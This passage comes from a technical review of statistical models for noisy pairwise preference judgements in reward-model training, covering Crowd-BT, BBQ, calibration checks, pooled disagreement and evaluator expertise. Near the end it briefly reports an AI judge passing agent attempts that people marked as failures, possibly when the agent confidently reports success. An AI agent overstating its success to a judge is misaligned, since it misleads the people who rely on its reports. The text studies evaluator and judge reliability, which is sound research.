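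Chen and colleagues fit Crowd-BT by alternately updating the scores and the η values. They add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps all the scores finite. In their main test, 624 annotators made 12,728 judgements about which of two documents was harder to read. With the best regularization for each method, the share of document pairs ordered correctly was 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry, 68.6% for a model with a separate noise variance for each annotator, and 69.8% for Crowd-BT.

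Jin and colleagues later used the same dataset and found that their noise-scale model did slightly better than Crowd-BT, with a rank correlation of 0.376 compared with 0.374. Their model allows negative β values, whereas a variance must be positive. The differences are too small to show which curve describes these annotators better.

Aczel and colleagues fit BBQ with the expectation-maximization algorithm. The first step computes the probability that each choice was informed:

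q·p / (q·p + (1 − q)/2),

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice. For an evaluator with q = 0.5, this is 0.64 for a choice with p = 0.9 and 0.17 for one with p = 0.1. The second step sets q to roughly the average of these probabilities over the evaluator's choices, and refits the item scores with each choice weighted by its probability. No round can make the fit worse, which is not guaranteed for ordinary gradient descent. A surprising choice has little influence in BBQ because it was probably a guess. In a model with a noise scale, it has a large influence unless the evaluator's β is low.

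Aczel and colleagues collected judgements of compressed images from raters who had passed a quality screening and from raters who had not. They repeatedly sampled the data at random and counted how often each method chose the same best item as it did on the full data.

| Method | All raters | Screened | Unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry without rater quality | 75.1% | 98.9% | 24.3% |
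| Crowd-BT | 85.3% | 98.6% | 33.2% |
| BBQ | 99.3% | 99.8% | 61.9% |

These figures measure stability, not correctness, because each method is compared with its own full-data result. But the images included an uncompressed original, which should rank first, and only BBQ ranked it first on the full unscreened data. The overall rankings hardly differed between methods, with correlations of 0.924 to 0.927 on all raters, so most of the benefit was in identifying the best item. Crowd-BT uses the same curve as BBQ, so its weaker results probably come from the fitting procedure and priors, not the model of the evaluator.

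### Perfect records and small samples

An evaluator who always picks the better answer has an infinite estimated β, just as an unbeaten answer has an infinite estimated utility. This often happens by chance. Someone with an 88% chance of being right on each question has a 28% chance of getting ten out of ten. In a joint fit, such an evaluator can dominate the estimated utilities. If we also fix the unit by setting the largest β to 1, as in the simulation by Freedman and colleagues, everyone else's β falls to zero. It is safer to set the group's average β to 1.

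Crowd-BT has a milder version of this problem because η cannot exceed 1. In the reading test, the method rated about half the annotators as perfect. The annotators were known to be fairly good, but they averaged only about 20 judgements each, so many of these perfect ratings are probably due to small samples.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the group's average, most strongly for evaluators with few comparisons. For instance, we can assume ln β is normally distributed across evaluators, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. About two-thirds of evaluators then have a β between 0.6 and 1.6. The table shows the most probable β for an evaluator who has answered questions with a known utility gap of 2.

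| Correct choices | β without shrinkage | β with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 1.5 |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 2.5 |

The assumed spread matters, so it is best to estimate it from the whole group. BBQ achieves a similar effect with a prior distribution on q. But shrinkage cannot replace missing data, and Aczel and colleagues found that BBQ can distinguish good raters from bad ones only when there are several raters and several comparisons from each.

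Joint fits also make evaluators who supply much of the data on particular answers look more consistent than they are, because the model measures their consistency against utilities that their own choices helped to set. Estimating each person's β from utilities fitted to everyone else's choices avoids this.

### Evaluators who reverse the scale

An evaluator who misreads the instructions and picks the worse answer errs systematically rather than at random. If this evaluator picks the better answer in only 6 of 50 comparisons, the log-odds are −1.99 and β is the exact negative of evaluator A's. These choices are as informative as A's if β can be negative, but a method that requires β to be at least zero would set it to zero and discard them. Assuming that ln β is normal also excludes negative values, so shrinkage would have to apply to β itself.

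Negative values of β create a new ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every utility and every β leaves the predictions unchanged. Jin and colleagues resolve it by starting every β at 1, which in effect assumes that most evaluators are trustworthy. They also ran simulations with a third of the evaluators reversed. With about 300 comparisons per evaluator, the method did about as well as when none were reversed, but with about 76 it sometimes failed badly.

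Joint fitting can nearly reverse the true ranking when most annotators are unreliable. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, annotators were right only a third of the time on average. When the researchers initialized Crowd-BT as if every annotator were perfect, it ordered just 10.9% of pairs correctly. When they instead set each annotator's initial η from five questions with known answers, accuracy rose to 89.7%. A few such questions are therefore worth including even in a project that relies on joint fitting.

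An evaluator with a negative estimate did not necessarily misread the instructions. Some raters in Aczel and colleagues' unscreened group agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, which could reflect mistakes, carelessness or different preferences. If their preferences differ, the assumption of shared utilities fails, and reversing their choices would misrepresent what they want.

### Remembered answers

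Every method here assumes that choices are independent, but a person who sees the same pair again may remember their earlier choice and repeat it. Fifty identical answers then contain little more information than one, yet they make the estimate of β infinite. An evaluator who would pick the better answer 73% of the time without memory has a 27% chance of picking the worse answer first. If they then repeat that choice every time, their estimated β is negative infinity.

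Evaluators are less likely to rely on memory if repeated pairs are several days apart, mixed with other questions, and shown with the answers' positions swapped. Swapping positions also prevents a habit of choosing the left-hand answer from looking like consistency. Using many different pairs is usually better still, since no one has to see the same pair often, but it requires knowing the utilities or estimating them jointly with the noise.

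Repetition is easier with AI evaluators because a model that starts each comparison in a new conversation has no memory of the previous one. However, their noise depends partly on the sampling temperature. When a model gives its verdict as a single token, the temperature divides the log-odds, so doubling it halves β. At a temperature of zero, the model normally gives the same verdict every time, so repeating the question doesn't show how close the two answers were. A comparison of β values between AI evaluators should therefore report the temperature used for each.

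## Checking the fitted model against the answers

Fitting software returns utilities and noise scales for almost any set of comparisons, even when the evaluators behave nothing like the model. Three checks help determine whether to trust the result: whether the model is calibrated on held-out choices, whether log-odds add along chains of answers, and whether separate fits for different groups and topics agree. These checks matter most when the data combine answers from people who want different things, because a standard fit then treats their disagreement as noise.

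### Calibration on held-out choices

A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one answer a 70% chance, evaluators pick that answer about 70% of the time. The check has three steps:

1. Before fitting, set aside some of the data at random. For a reward model, set aside whole prompts, because pairs from one ranking share noise draws. If each answer has its own utility, set aside single comparisons instead, since an answer missing from the training data would have no utility.
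2. Fit the model to the rest and predict each held-out pair, counting from the answer the model favours, so that every prediction lies between 50% and 100%.
3. Sort the pairs into bands, such as 65% to 75%, and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of choices that went that way.

For a measured rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is 6.4 percentage points with 200 independent pairs and 3 points with about 900. The pairs have to be new, because an unpenalised maximum-likelihood fit with free utilities always makes Σ utility gap × (choice − prediction) equal zero on its own training data. Its predictions there look neither too extreme nor too close to 50% overall, however badly the model describes the evaluators.

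Fitting σ(b·gap) to the held-out choices, with the fitted gaps held fixed, summarises the result in one number, b. If b is 0.5, the fitted gaps are twice as wide as they should be, often because of overfitting, and multiplying all the scores by 0.5 corrects them. Rescaling can't correct a calibration curve of the wrong shape. For example, if predictions are accurate up to 85% but evaluators choose the favourite only 93% of the time when the model predicts 99%, some evaluators may be guessing or may be much noisier than others.

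### How pooling turns disagreement into noise

Suppose 70% of people favour answer A by 3 and the other 30% favour B by 3, all with s = 1. Someone in the majority picks A 95.3% of the time, and someone in the minority picks it 4.7% of the time. The pooled share is

0.7 × 0.953 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.681,

which corresponds to log-odds of 0.76. A standard fit therefore describes a single noisy evaluator with a utility gap of 0.76. To keep the gap at 3, we would need a noise scale of about 4, although every real evaluator has a scale of 1. Calibration doesn't reveal the mistake, because 68.1% of choices by new people from the same population will also go to A. The prediction is wrong only for individuals, who pick A either nearly always or almost never.

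As in the earlier 75/25 example, asking the same people twice does reveal it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give an exact rule. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance across people of each person's average choice. Then

(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person changes their answer) = τ/2.

In the example, two people drawn at random disagree 43.4% of the time, but one person asked twice changes their answer only 9.0% of the time. If everyone answered like the noisy evaluator in the fitted model, both figures would be 43.4%. Retesting 100 people who don't remember their first choices is therefore enough to tell the two cases apart.

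The same 68.1% could arise if 36% of people always pick A and the other 64% have no preference and choose at random. Saravanan and colleagues find that forced choices cannot show how many people have no preference, even when the questions are repeated, but a "no preference" button measures this directly. Disagreement may also come from an unclear prompt. For such reasons, Khorasani and colleagues do not assume that their prompt-specific scale measures annotation noise.

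### Adding up the log-odds

If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.881. To test this, have evaluators compare all three pairs and compute

cycle sum = L(A over B) + L(B over C) + L(C over A),

where L is the logarithm of wins divided by losses. The model predicts a sum of zero. The standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each of the six counts, and a result more than about two standard errors from zero is evidence against the model.

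The table shows how the test responds to three departures from the model. The last column gives the number of comparisons per pair needed to detect each one 80% of the time.

| Source of the choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle sum | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups with firm rankings ABC, BCA and CAB | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.08 | 25 |
| 70% with utilities 3, 1.5 and 0, and 30% with 0, 1.5 and 3 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.681 | 0.28 | 1,300 |
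| One evaluator with normal noise | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.891 | −0.10 | 15,600 |

The test is therefore good at finding strong cycles, fairly slow to find this mixture of opposed groups, and nearly useless for telling normal noise from Gumbel noise. The second row extends the 70/30 example with an answer in the middle. Everyone in it follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the first two shares imply a share of 0.739 for A over C, whereas the true share is 0.681. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot always represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry evaluators, and this row is an example.

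Cycle sums break down when an answer wins every comparison, and with many answers there are too many triples to examine one by one. An alternative is to add up

(observed wins − predicted wins)² / (n·p(1 − p))

over all pairs, where n is the number of comparisons of the pair and p the fitted probability. If the model holds, the total roughly follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs, minus the number of answers, plus one.

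The earlier example of 60 comparisons of three answers has one degree of freedom, so a correct model gives a total above 3.84 about one time in 20. The original wins of 15, 14 and 18 give a total of 0.06. The alternative wins of 13, 12 and 20 led to the same fitted utilities but give a total of 5.1, which is evidence against the model. The approximation is rough with so few comparisons. Reward-model datasets rarely repeat a pair, so using either test requires collecting repeated comparisons for a sample of prompts.

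### What pairwise answers cannot identify

Passing these tests does not show that evaluators agree. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a population in which half the people have utilities exactly opposite to those of the other half. Since σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, every pair splits 50/50, however strongly people feel. The pooled data look as if nobody had any preferences, and every cycle sum is zero.

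Choices among three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the people have utilities 3, 0 and −3 for A, B and C, and the other half have −3, 0 and 3. Each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But B wins only 4.7% of three-way choices, whereas it would win a third of them under indifference. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometric theorem to show that one best-of-three choice per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. The result requires each person's utility to be a weighted sum of known features, and the features to vary sufficiently between answers.

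Pairwise data can be enough under stronger assumptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that with exactly two types of evaluator and at least five answers, the pairwise probabilities determine both sets of utilities and the share of each type, except in rare special cases. Counting equations suggests why the minimum is five. Five answers give 10 pairwise probabilities and 9 unknowns (four utilities for each type, plus the share), while four answers give 6 probabilities and 7 unknowns. The theorem assumes the probabilities are known exactly, so it does not give the number of comparisons a project would need, and usually nobody can be sure that there are only two types.

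### Separate fits by group and topic

If several groups have compared the same answers, we can fit the model to each group separately with s = 1, shift each group's utilities to add up to zero, and plot one group's utilities against another's. If the points lie close to a rising straight line through the origin, the groups agree about the answers and differ at most in noise, and the slope gives the ratio of their noise scales. If the points lie farther from any such line than sampling error would explain, the groups have different utilities.

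A likelihood-ratio test compares the log-likelihood when each group has its own utilities with the log-likelihood when all groups share utilities but have separate scales. If the groups do share utilities, twice the difference roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (G − 1)(K − 2) degrees of freedom, for G groups and K answers. With only two answers, the test has no degrees of freedom, because a change of scale can explain any difference in the size of the gap between their utilities. It is best to choose the groups in advance, for instance by profession, language or the instructions they received, because a search through many splits will turn up some differences by chance.

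In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity, mood or instructions. Instructions had a large effect in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some evaluators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each group's choices and on both together, then tested the models on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

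| Training comparisons | Agrees with people on the more helpful answer | Scores the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% | 0.77 |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% | 0.53 |

The separate fits show clearly that the two parts reward different things. The r² column gives the share of the variation in utility that the text explains. It comes from a variant of the reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's utility. This share fell when the researchers mixed the two objectives. Ordinary noise also lowers r², so a low value shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

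The equivalent check for topics is to train on one topic and predict held-out choices on another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82.2% of the test pairs correctly, while those trained on two datasets with many safety comparisons got 74.0% and 74.8% right. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the figures measure agreement with that model, not with people. Such a drop may mean that different qualities matter in the two topics, or only that the model learned little about the second topic from the training data.

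### What a pooled fit recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even when no set of utilities matches the pooled choices, the fitted utilities rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. This is because the fit makes each answer's predicted wins equal its observed wins. If evaluators compare every pair equally often, an answer's predicted wins rise with its utility, so the answer that wins more often must have the higher fitted utility.

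The Borda order can differ from the order of average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while a minority depends on that information. A pooled fit favours the answers that leave out the grants, because each person's vote counts equally, however strong their preference.

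Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries. One group loves long summaries, a group of equal size loves short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they beat each alternative in 50.3% of pooled comparisons, so the fit ranks them first.

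The Borda order also depends on how often each answer is sampled for comparison. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group has utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for answers A, B and C, and a second group of equal size has utilities of 3, 9 and 4. If A and B are equally common, the fitted model ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the sampled answers but A first when C makes up 4%, even with unlimited data. To see how often this could happen, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Sampling the options differently could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The survey respondents chose among fixed options, so the rate for chatbot answers could be quite different.

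Both papers prove that no method can, in general, learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. In the 70/30 example, A leads by 1.2 on average. But if 72% of people favour A by 2.86 and 28% favour B by 20, A's share is the same 68.1%, yet B leads by 3.5 on average. It is also debatable whether the average is the right goal, because it assumes that one unit of utility matters equally to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

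According to Pukdee and colleagues, with enough data the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), with each pair weighted by how often evaluators compare it. They simulated choices that followed a Bradley-Terry model, then altered the probabilities so that no utilities could match them, without changing the closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted utilities approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was wrong. Stable utilities with narrow error bars are therefore no evidence that the model fits.

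A good fit also does not show that evaluators have Gumbel noise. Suppose a developer makes each training pair by drawing a "chosen" answer from a strong chatbot and, independently, a "rejected" one from a weak chatbot. Pukdee and colleagues show that such data always fit a Bradley-Terry model, even though nobody judged the answers. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the strong chatbot's probability of producing it and the weak chatbot's. They add that the model is more doubtful when developers create the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are not independent.

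### When a richer reward model does not help

A poor fit may also mean that the reward model misses some feature of the answers that evaluators care about. Dong and colleagues separate this cause from disagreement that no scores can reproduce. They study reward models that turn each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the score from that list alone. The excess loss of such a model is its loss beyond that of a model that predicts every pooled probability correctly, and it equals the sum of an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from answers that the representation fails to distinguish. The agreement cost arises when no scores match the remaining probabilities.

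Their example is the cycle with probabilities of 2/3 from the table of cycle sums. Answers A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A representation with only the first feature is the same for A and C. Its average probabilities are all one half, which equal scores match perfectly, so the entire excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. With both features, all three answers have different representations, but the best scores are still equal, so the loss is again 0.057, all of it agreement cost.

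Dong and colleagues proved that the embedding loss never rises as a representation gains detail, while a lower bound on the agreement cost never falls. In experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total of the loss and the cost was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more detailed representation that keeps every earlier distinction can reproduce all the earlier scores, so the best achievable total cannot rise unless something restricts the scores or the fitting falls short of the optimum. Cycles alone therefore cannot explain why the total rose beyond the intermediate level. If large cycle sums remain after adding relevant features, a larger reward model that gives each answer a single score will not remove them.

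### Matching the repair to the failure

| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions too extreme at every level | Overfitting | Multiply the scores by b, or collect more data |
| Predictions too extreme only for lopsided pairs | Guessing or unequal noise | Add a guessing rate or a scale for each evaluator |
| Group utilities on a line with a slope other than 1 | Unequal noise | Share the utilities and fit separate scales |
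| Group utilities off the line, and few changes on a retest | Different preferences | Fit separate utilities |
| Many "no preference" answers | Equal answers or an unclear question | Clarify the question or allow ties |
| Large cycle sums | Pooled disagreement, or criteria that change between pairs | Fit separate utilities, or report win rates |

Saravanan and colleagues turn part of this into a rule for each question, which is to ask for more information if many people have no preference, personalise if lasting disagreement is high, and otherwise treat the variation as noise. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous forced choices did little better than chance at finding the right action. Adding both repeats and a "no preference" option made it reliable. The project chooses the thresholds.

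When preferences differ and nobody knows the groups, the data must record which choices came from the same evaluator. EM-DPO, a method by Chidambaram and colleagues, starts with a chosen number of groups and uses all of each evaluator's choices to estimate the probability that the evaluator belongs to each group. It then trains a separate chatbot for each group, weighting the choices by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. Shirali and colleagues use just two choices per person to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people and to approximately correct the pooled fit.

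A team that knows the types and needs one score for everyone can fit each type separately and average the utilities. Shirali and colleagues also found a way to learn the average directly. When one member of each type judges the same pair, the odds that all pick A rather than all pick B are the product of their individual odds. The log-odds among unanimous verdicts are therefore the sum of the utility gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. But ten people who represent the 70/30 population would all agree on that pair only about once in 13,000 attempts. With more than three types, any consistent direct method has to discard the split verdicts, so separate fits make far better use of the data.

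A leaderboard can avoid utilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of each preference with any machine-learning model, computes a chosen summary such as the average win rate, and corrects for the model's errors to obtain valid confidence intervals. The win rate still depends on which models are compared, but it has a clear meaning even when choices form cycles. Nash learning, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, can also handle cycles. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mixture. For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, that mixture gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

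These checks are often unnecessary. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled fit orders answers by average utility whenever hidden context acts like independent noise, Gumbel or not, with the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions on the distribution's shape. If people broadly agree, as they may about which of two explanations contains a factual error, the simple model is good enough for choosing the better answer, though uses that depend on the size of the utility gaps also require good calibration. If one answer wins 90% of comparisons in every group, even a model that fails the additivity test will probably rank that pair correctly.

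## Deciding whether the noise scale measures expertise

Several papers treat an evaluator's noise scale as a measure of expertise. This is right only if the differences the evaluator perceives between answers match the true differences.

### A proposal that equates low noise with expertise

Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, explicitly link the noise scale to expertise. They use human comparisons to improve prediction models rather than chatbots. Suppose a carmaker wants to predict what buyers would pay for an electric car from about 50 features, of which only five to eight matter. Survey answers make poor training data because people round their figures and misread the features. A fitted coefficient can even have the wrong sign. In one simulation with 2,000 data points, the fitted effect of price on demand was +0.47 when the true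 effect was −0.5. Cao and Bayati would therefore show a manager two models' predictions for the same car, such as $52,000 and $41,000, and ask which is more plausible.

In the paper's main example, a model's utility is minus the distance between its prediction and the true value. Each judgement adds Gumbel noise with a parameter γ, which the paper describes as the evaluator's expert level. Despite that name, a larger γ means less expertise. An evaluator picks the better prediction with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap/γ)), where the gap is the difference in utility, so γ is the noise scale s and the best experts have a γ near zero.

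The method has two stages. The first uses ordinary noisy labels and the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, to find which features matter. The second uses comparisons to refine the remaining coefficients, with a noise-tolerant version of repeatedly halving a range. To locate a number between 0 and 100, the algorithm first offers two candidates equally far above and below 50. If evaluators never erred, a vote for the upper candidate would rule out everything below 50, and the next question would be centred on 75. To allow for errors, the algorithm does two things:

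1. It repeats the question until one candidate's lead in votes is too large to be luck.
2. It moves probability towards the winning side without discarding the other. If it trusts the verdict at 90%, the lower half keeps a tenth of the probability, and the next question is centred on the new median, about 72.

If the votes are still close after a fixed number of repeats, the algorithm stops and returns the current midpoint, because the true value is probably near it.

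Whether comparisons beat labels depends on how fast the utility gap vanishes as the midpoint approaches the truth. Cao and Bayati assume that at a small distance x, the gap is at least proportional to x^κ, with κ between 0 and 1. The comparisons needed for a precision of ε then grow as 1/ε^(2κ), while the labels needed grow as 1/ε². For small ε, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two-stage method needs less data when

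v/k^κ > ε^(2−2κ),

where v is the variance of the label noise and k is the number of features that matter. They call the left-hand side the label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy ratio. When κ is near 0, evaluators stay accurate however close the candidates are, and comparisons win easily. When κ = 1, comparisons win only if v is larger than k. Judging by absolute prediction error, as in their main example, gives κ = 1, the least favourable case.

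The noise scale does not appear in this condition because it affects only the constants, but those constants still matter. In simulations with ten relevant features and label noise with a standard deviation of 2, the two-stage method performed better for κ up to about 0.5 when s was 0.8, but only up to about 0.3 when s was 1.1.

### Simulated, AI and human evaluators

Cao and Bayati tested the method on 71,023 Kickstarter crowdfunding campaigns by predicting how much each raised relative to its goal. They spent either the whole budget on labels, which were real campaign results, or 90% on labels and 10% on comparisons. The table shows how much the comparisons changed R², the share of variation among new campaigns that the model explained.

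| Total budget | Simulated, s = 0.25 | Simulated, s = 0.01 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.069 | +0.071 | +0.063 | +0.086 | +0.084 |
| 250 | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.007 |
| 500 | −0.017 | −0.016 | −0.141 | −0.037 | −0.057 |

Comparisons helped when labels were scarce but did harm when labels were plentiful. A 25-fold difference in s had almost no effect, because the algorithm queried the campaigns on which the two candidates disagreed most.

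The simulated evaluator compared each prediction with a "belief", another model trained on 56,818 campaigns (R² = 0.459), because it did not know the true results. The noise scale, s, controlled only how closely its choices followed that belief. At s = 0 it would have been perfectly consistent but no better informed than the belief, so s did not measure most of its expertise.

The Claude models read the text of eight campaigns at a time and voted on each. Haiku's votes matched the true results 52% to 60% of the time, Sonnet's 61% to 69% and Opus's 64% to 70%. Haiku's accuracy fell from 59% to 52% as the label budget grew, because a better first stage left candidates that were harder to tell apart. Someone who calculated the noise scale s from accuracy alone, ignoring the shrinking gap between candidates, would conclude that Haiku's noise had risen 4.5-fold, although the model had not changed.

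In one study, paid online workers chose which of two numbers was closer to the number of dots in a square. The study estimated only the ratio of the gap's strength to s, so it did not isolate s either. The estimate of κ was 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.25, so the workers could have been close to either extreme.

### Consistent but wrong

Suppose the more accurate of two answers is better by 1, but an evaluator adds 2 to the other answer for its confident style. The perceived gap is 1 − 2 = −1. With a noise scale of s = 0.25, this evaluator picks the worse answer 98% of the time. An unbiased evaluator with s = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time. If both judge the pair again, the biased evaluator repeats the first choice 96% of the time and the unbiased one only 61%. A project that selected evaluators for low noise would therefore keep the biased one.

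Collecting more judgements widens the gap in accuracy. The majority of five independent judgements is right 88% of the time if the evaluators are like the unbiased one, and less than 0.01% of the time if they are like the biased one. Greater care also makes the biased evaluator less accurate. They would be right 27% of the time at s = 1, but are right only 2% of the time at s = 0.25.

Cao and Bayati do allow for bias, but only as an amount that an evaluator adds to every candidate's utility. Like any constant added to every utility, it cancels: a lenient examiner who gives every essay five extra marks puts them in the same order as a strict one. Bias that depends on the option does not cancel:

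log-odds of picking A = (u_A − u_B + b_A − b_B)/s,

where b_A and b_B are the amounts the evaluator wrongly adds to each answer. The theory excludes such bias by assuming that the preferred candidate always lies in the direction of the truth. If the manager believes every car is worth $5,000 more than it is, the algorithm will settle on a price $5,000 too high, and further comparisons will only increase its confidence.

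How bad the biased evaluator looks depends on the test:

| Pair | Biased, s = 0.25 | Unbiased, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better by 1, and the worse answer sounds confident | 2% right | 73% right |
| Better by 1, and both sound equally confident | 98% | 73% |
| Better by 1, and the better answer sounds confident | above 99.9% | 73% |
| Better by 3, and the worse answer sounds confident | 98% | 95% |

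A test made only of easy pairs, or of pairs with matching styles, would rate the biased evaluator as the greater expert. If the confident style is equally likely to belong to either answer and the true gap is always 1, the biased evaluator is right 51% of the time. Calibration against the known gap would then give s = 28 instead of 0.25. Fitting all evaluators together can be worse still, because if most of them reward confidence, the fitted utilities will include it, and the unbiased evaluator may seem to have the scale reversed.

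Real evaluators have biases of this kind. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who judged dense answers with many references to be better, whether or not the references were credible. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people were asked which of two texts a human had written. They found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Telling them the right answers partly corrected this mistake, which repeating the questions alone could not have done.

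AI judges can err in one direction too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge passed 39.9% of the attempts that people marked as failures, but failed only 1.8% of those they marked as successes. This leniency would cancel in comparisons if it applied equally to every attempt, but not if the judge passes attempts because the agent confidently reports success.

### What else moves the estimated scale

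Working conditions can change s even when an evaluator's knowledge stays the same. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) lists inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes among the causes of avoidable disagreement. It also notes that long or complex tasks cause errors through fatigue, and recommends short tasks and practice rounds. A tired specialist with vague instructions could easily have a larger s than a fresh novice with clear ones, so evaluators have to work under the same conditions before their scales can be compared.

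Strict instructions can also lower s without improving judgement. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA worked hard to get high agreement on how violent television programmes were. The coders were consistent, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

People disagree about answers that are close in quality, even when s is constant. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. Among the five people kept in the analysis, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer. When both people picked an answer, they usually picked the same one. The study dropped the sixth person for agreeing less with the others (0.49) than they agreed among themselves (0.56). That rule removes careless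 people, but it would also remove the only expert on a panel of novices.

### Expertise on one topic only

A doctor may be an excellent judge of medical answers and a poor judge of poems. Liu and colleagues call a single β for each person restrictive for this reason, and describe models in which it varies with the type of prompt or depends on the evaluator's background. In terms of s, evaluator j judging topic t picks X over Y with probability

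σ((u_X − u_Y)/s_jt).

Suppose the doctor has s = 0.25 on medicine and s = 2 on poetry. At a gap of 1, they are right 98% of the time on medicine and 62% on poetry. If half the questions come from each topic, a single scale fitted to both would be 0.71, which predicts 80% on each. Training the reward model with that scale would give the doctor's judgments too little weight on medicine and too much on poetry.

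A separate noise scale for each evaluator and topic is hard to interpret, because each topic's utilities have their own arbitrary unit. The data can show that the doctor is more consistent than a poet on medicine. They can show that the doctor is more consistent on medicine than on poetry only if something else puts the two topics' utilities in the same unit. Fifty evaluators and eight topics also require 400 scales, so most projects will have to pull each estimate towards the evaluator's overall average.

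Agreement between experts varies by topic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Agreement may have been higher for law because the experts had greater expertise, because legal questions have clearer standards, or because the reports differed more in quality. We can't distinguish these explanations from agreement alone.

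### How experts differ from other evaluators

The clearest recent comparison of experts and ordinary readers concerns fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers trained at top US writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to choose between short passages by people and by AI models. Neither group knew which was which. Agreement on writing quality (kappa) was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers.

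More noise alone can't explain why the general readers chose differently from the trained writers. When the AI models had received only instructions and examples, the reported odds ratios imply that trained writers picked the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. A larger noise scale can move a probability closer to 50% but not past it, so the two groups must have valued different things.

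The trained writers' agreement does not prove that their taste was better either. They had written the human passages themselves, although nobody judged their own, and had trained in similar programmes. When the researchers fine-tuned an AI model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages (58% for trained writers and 70% for general readers).

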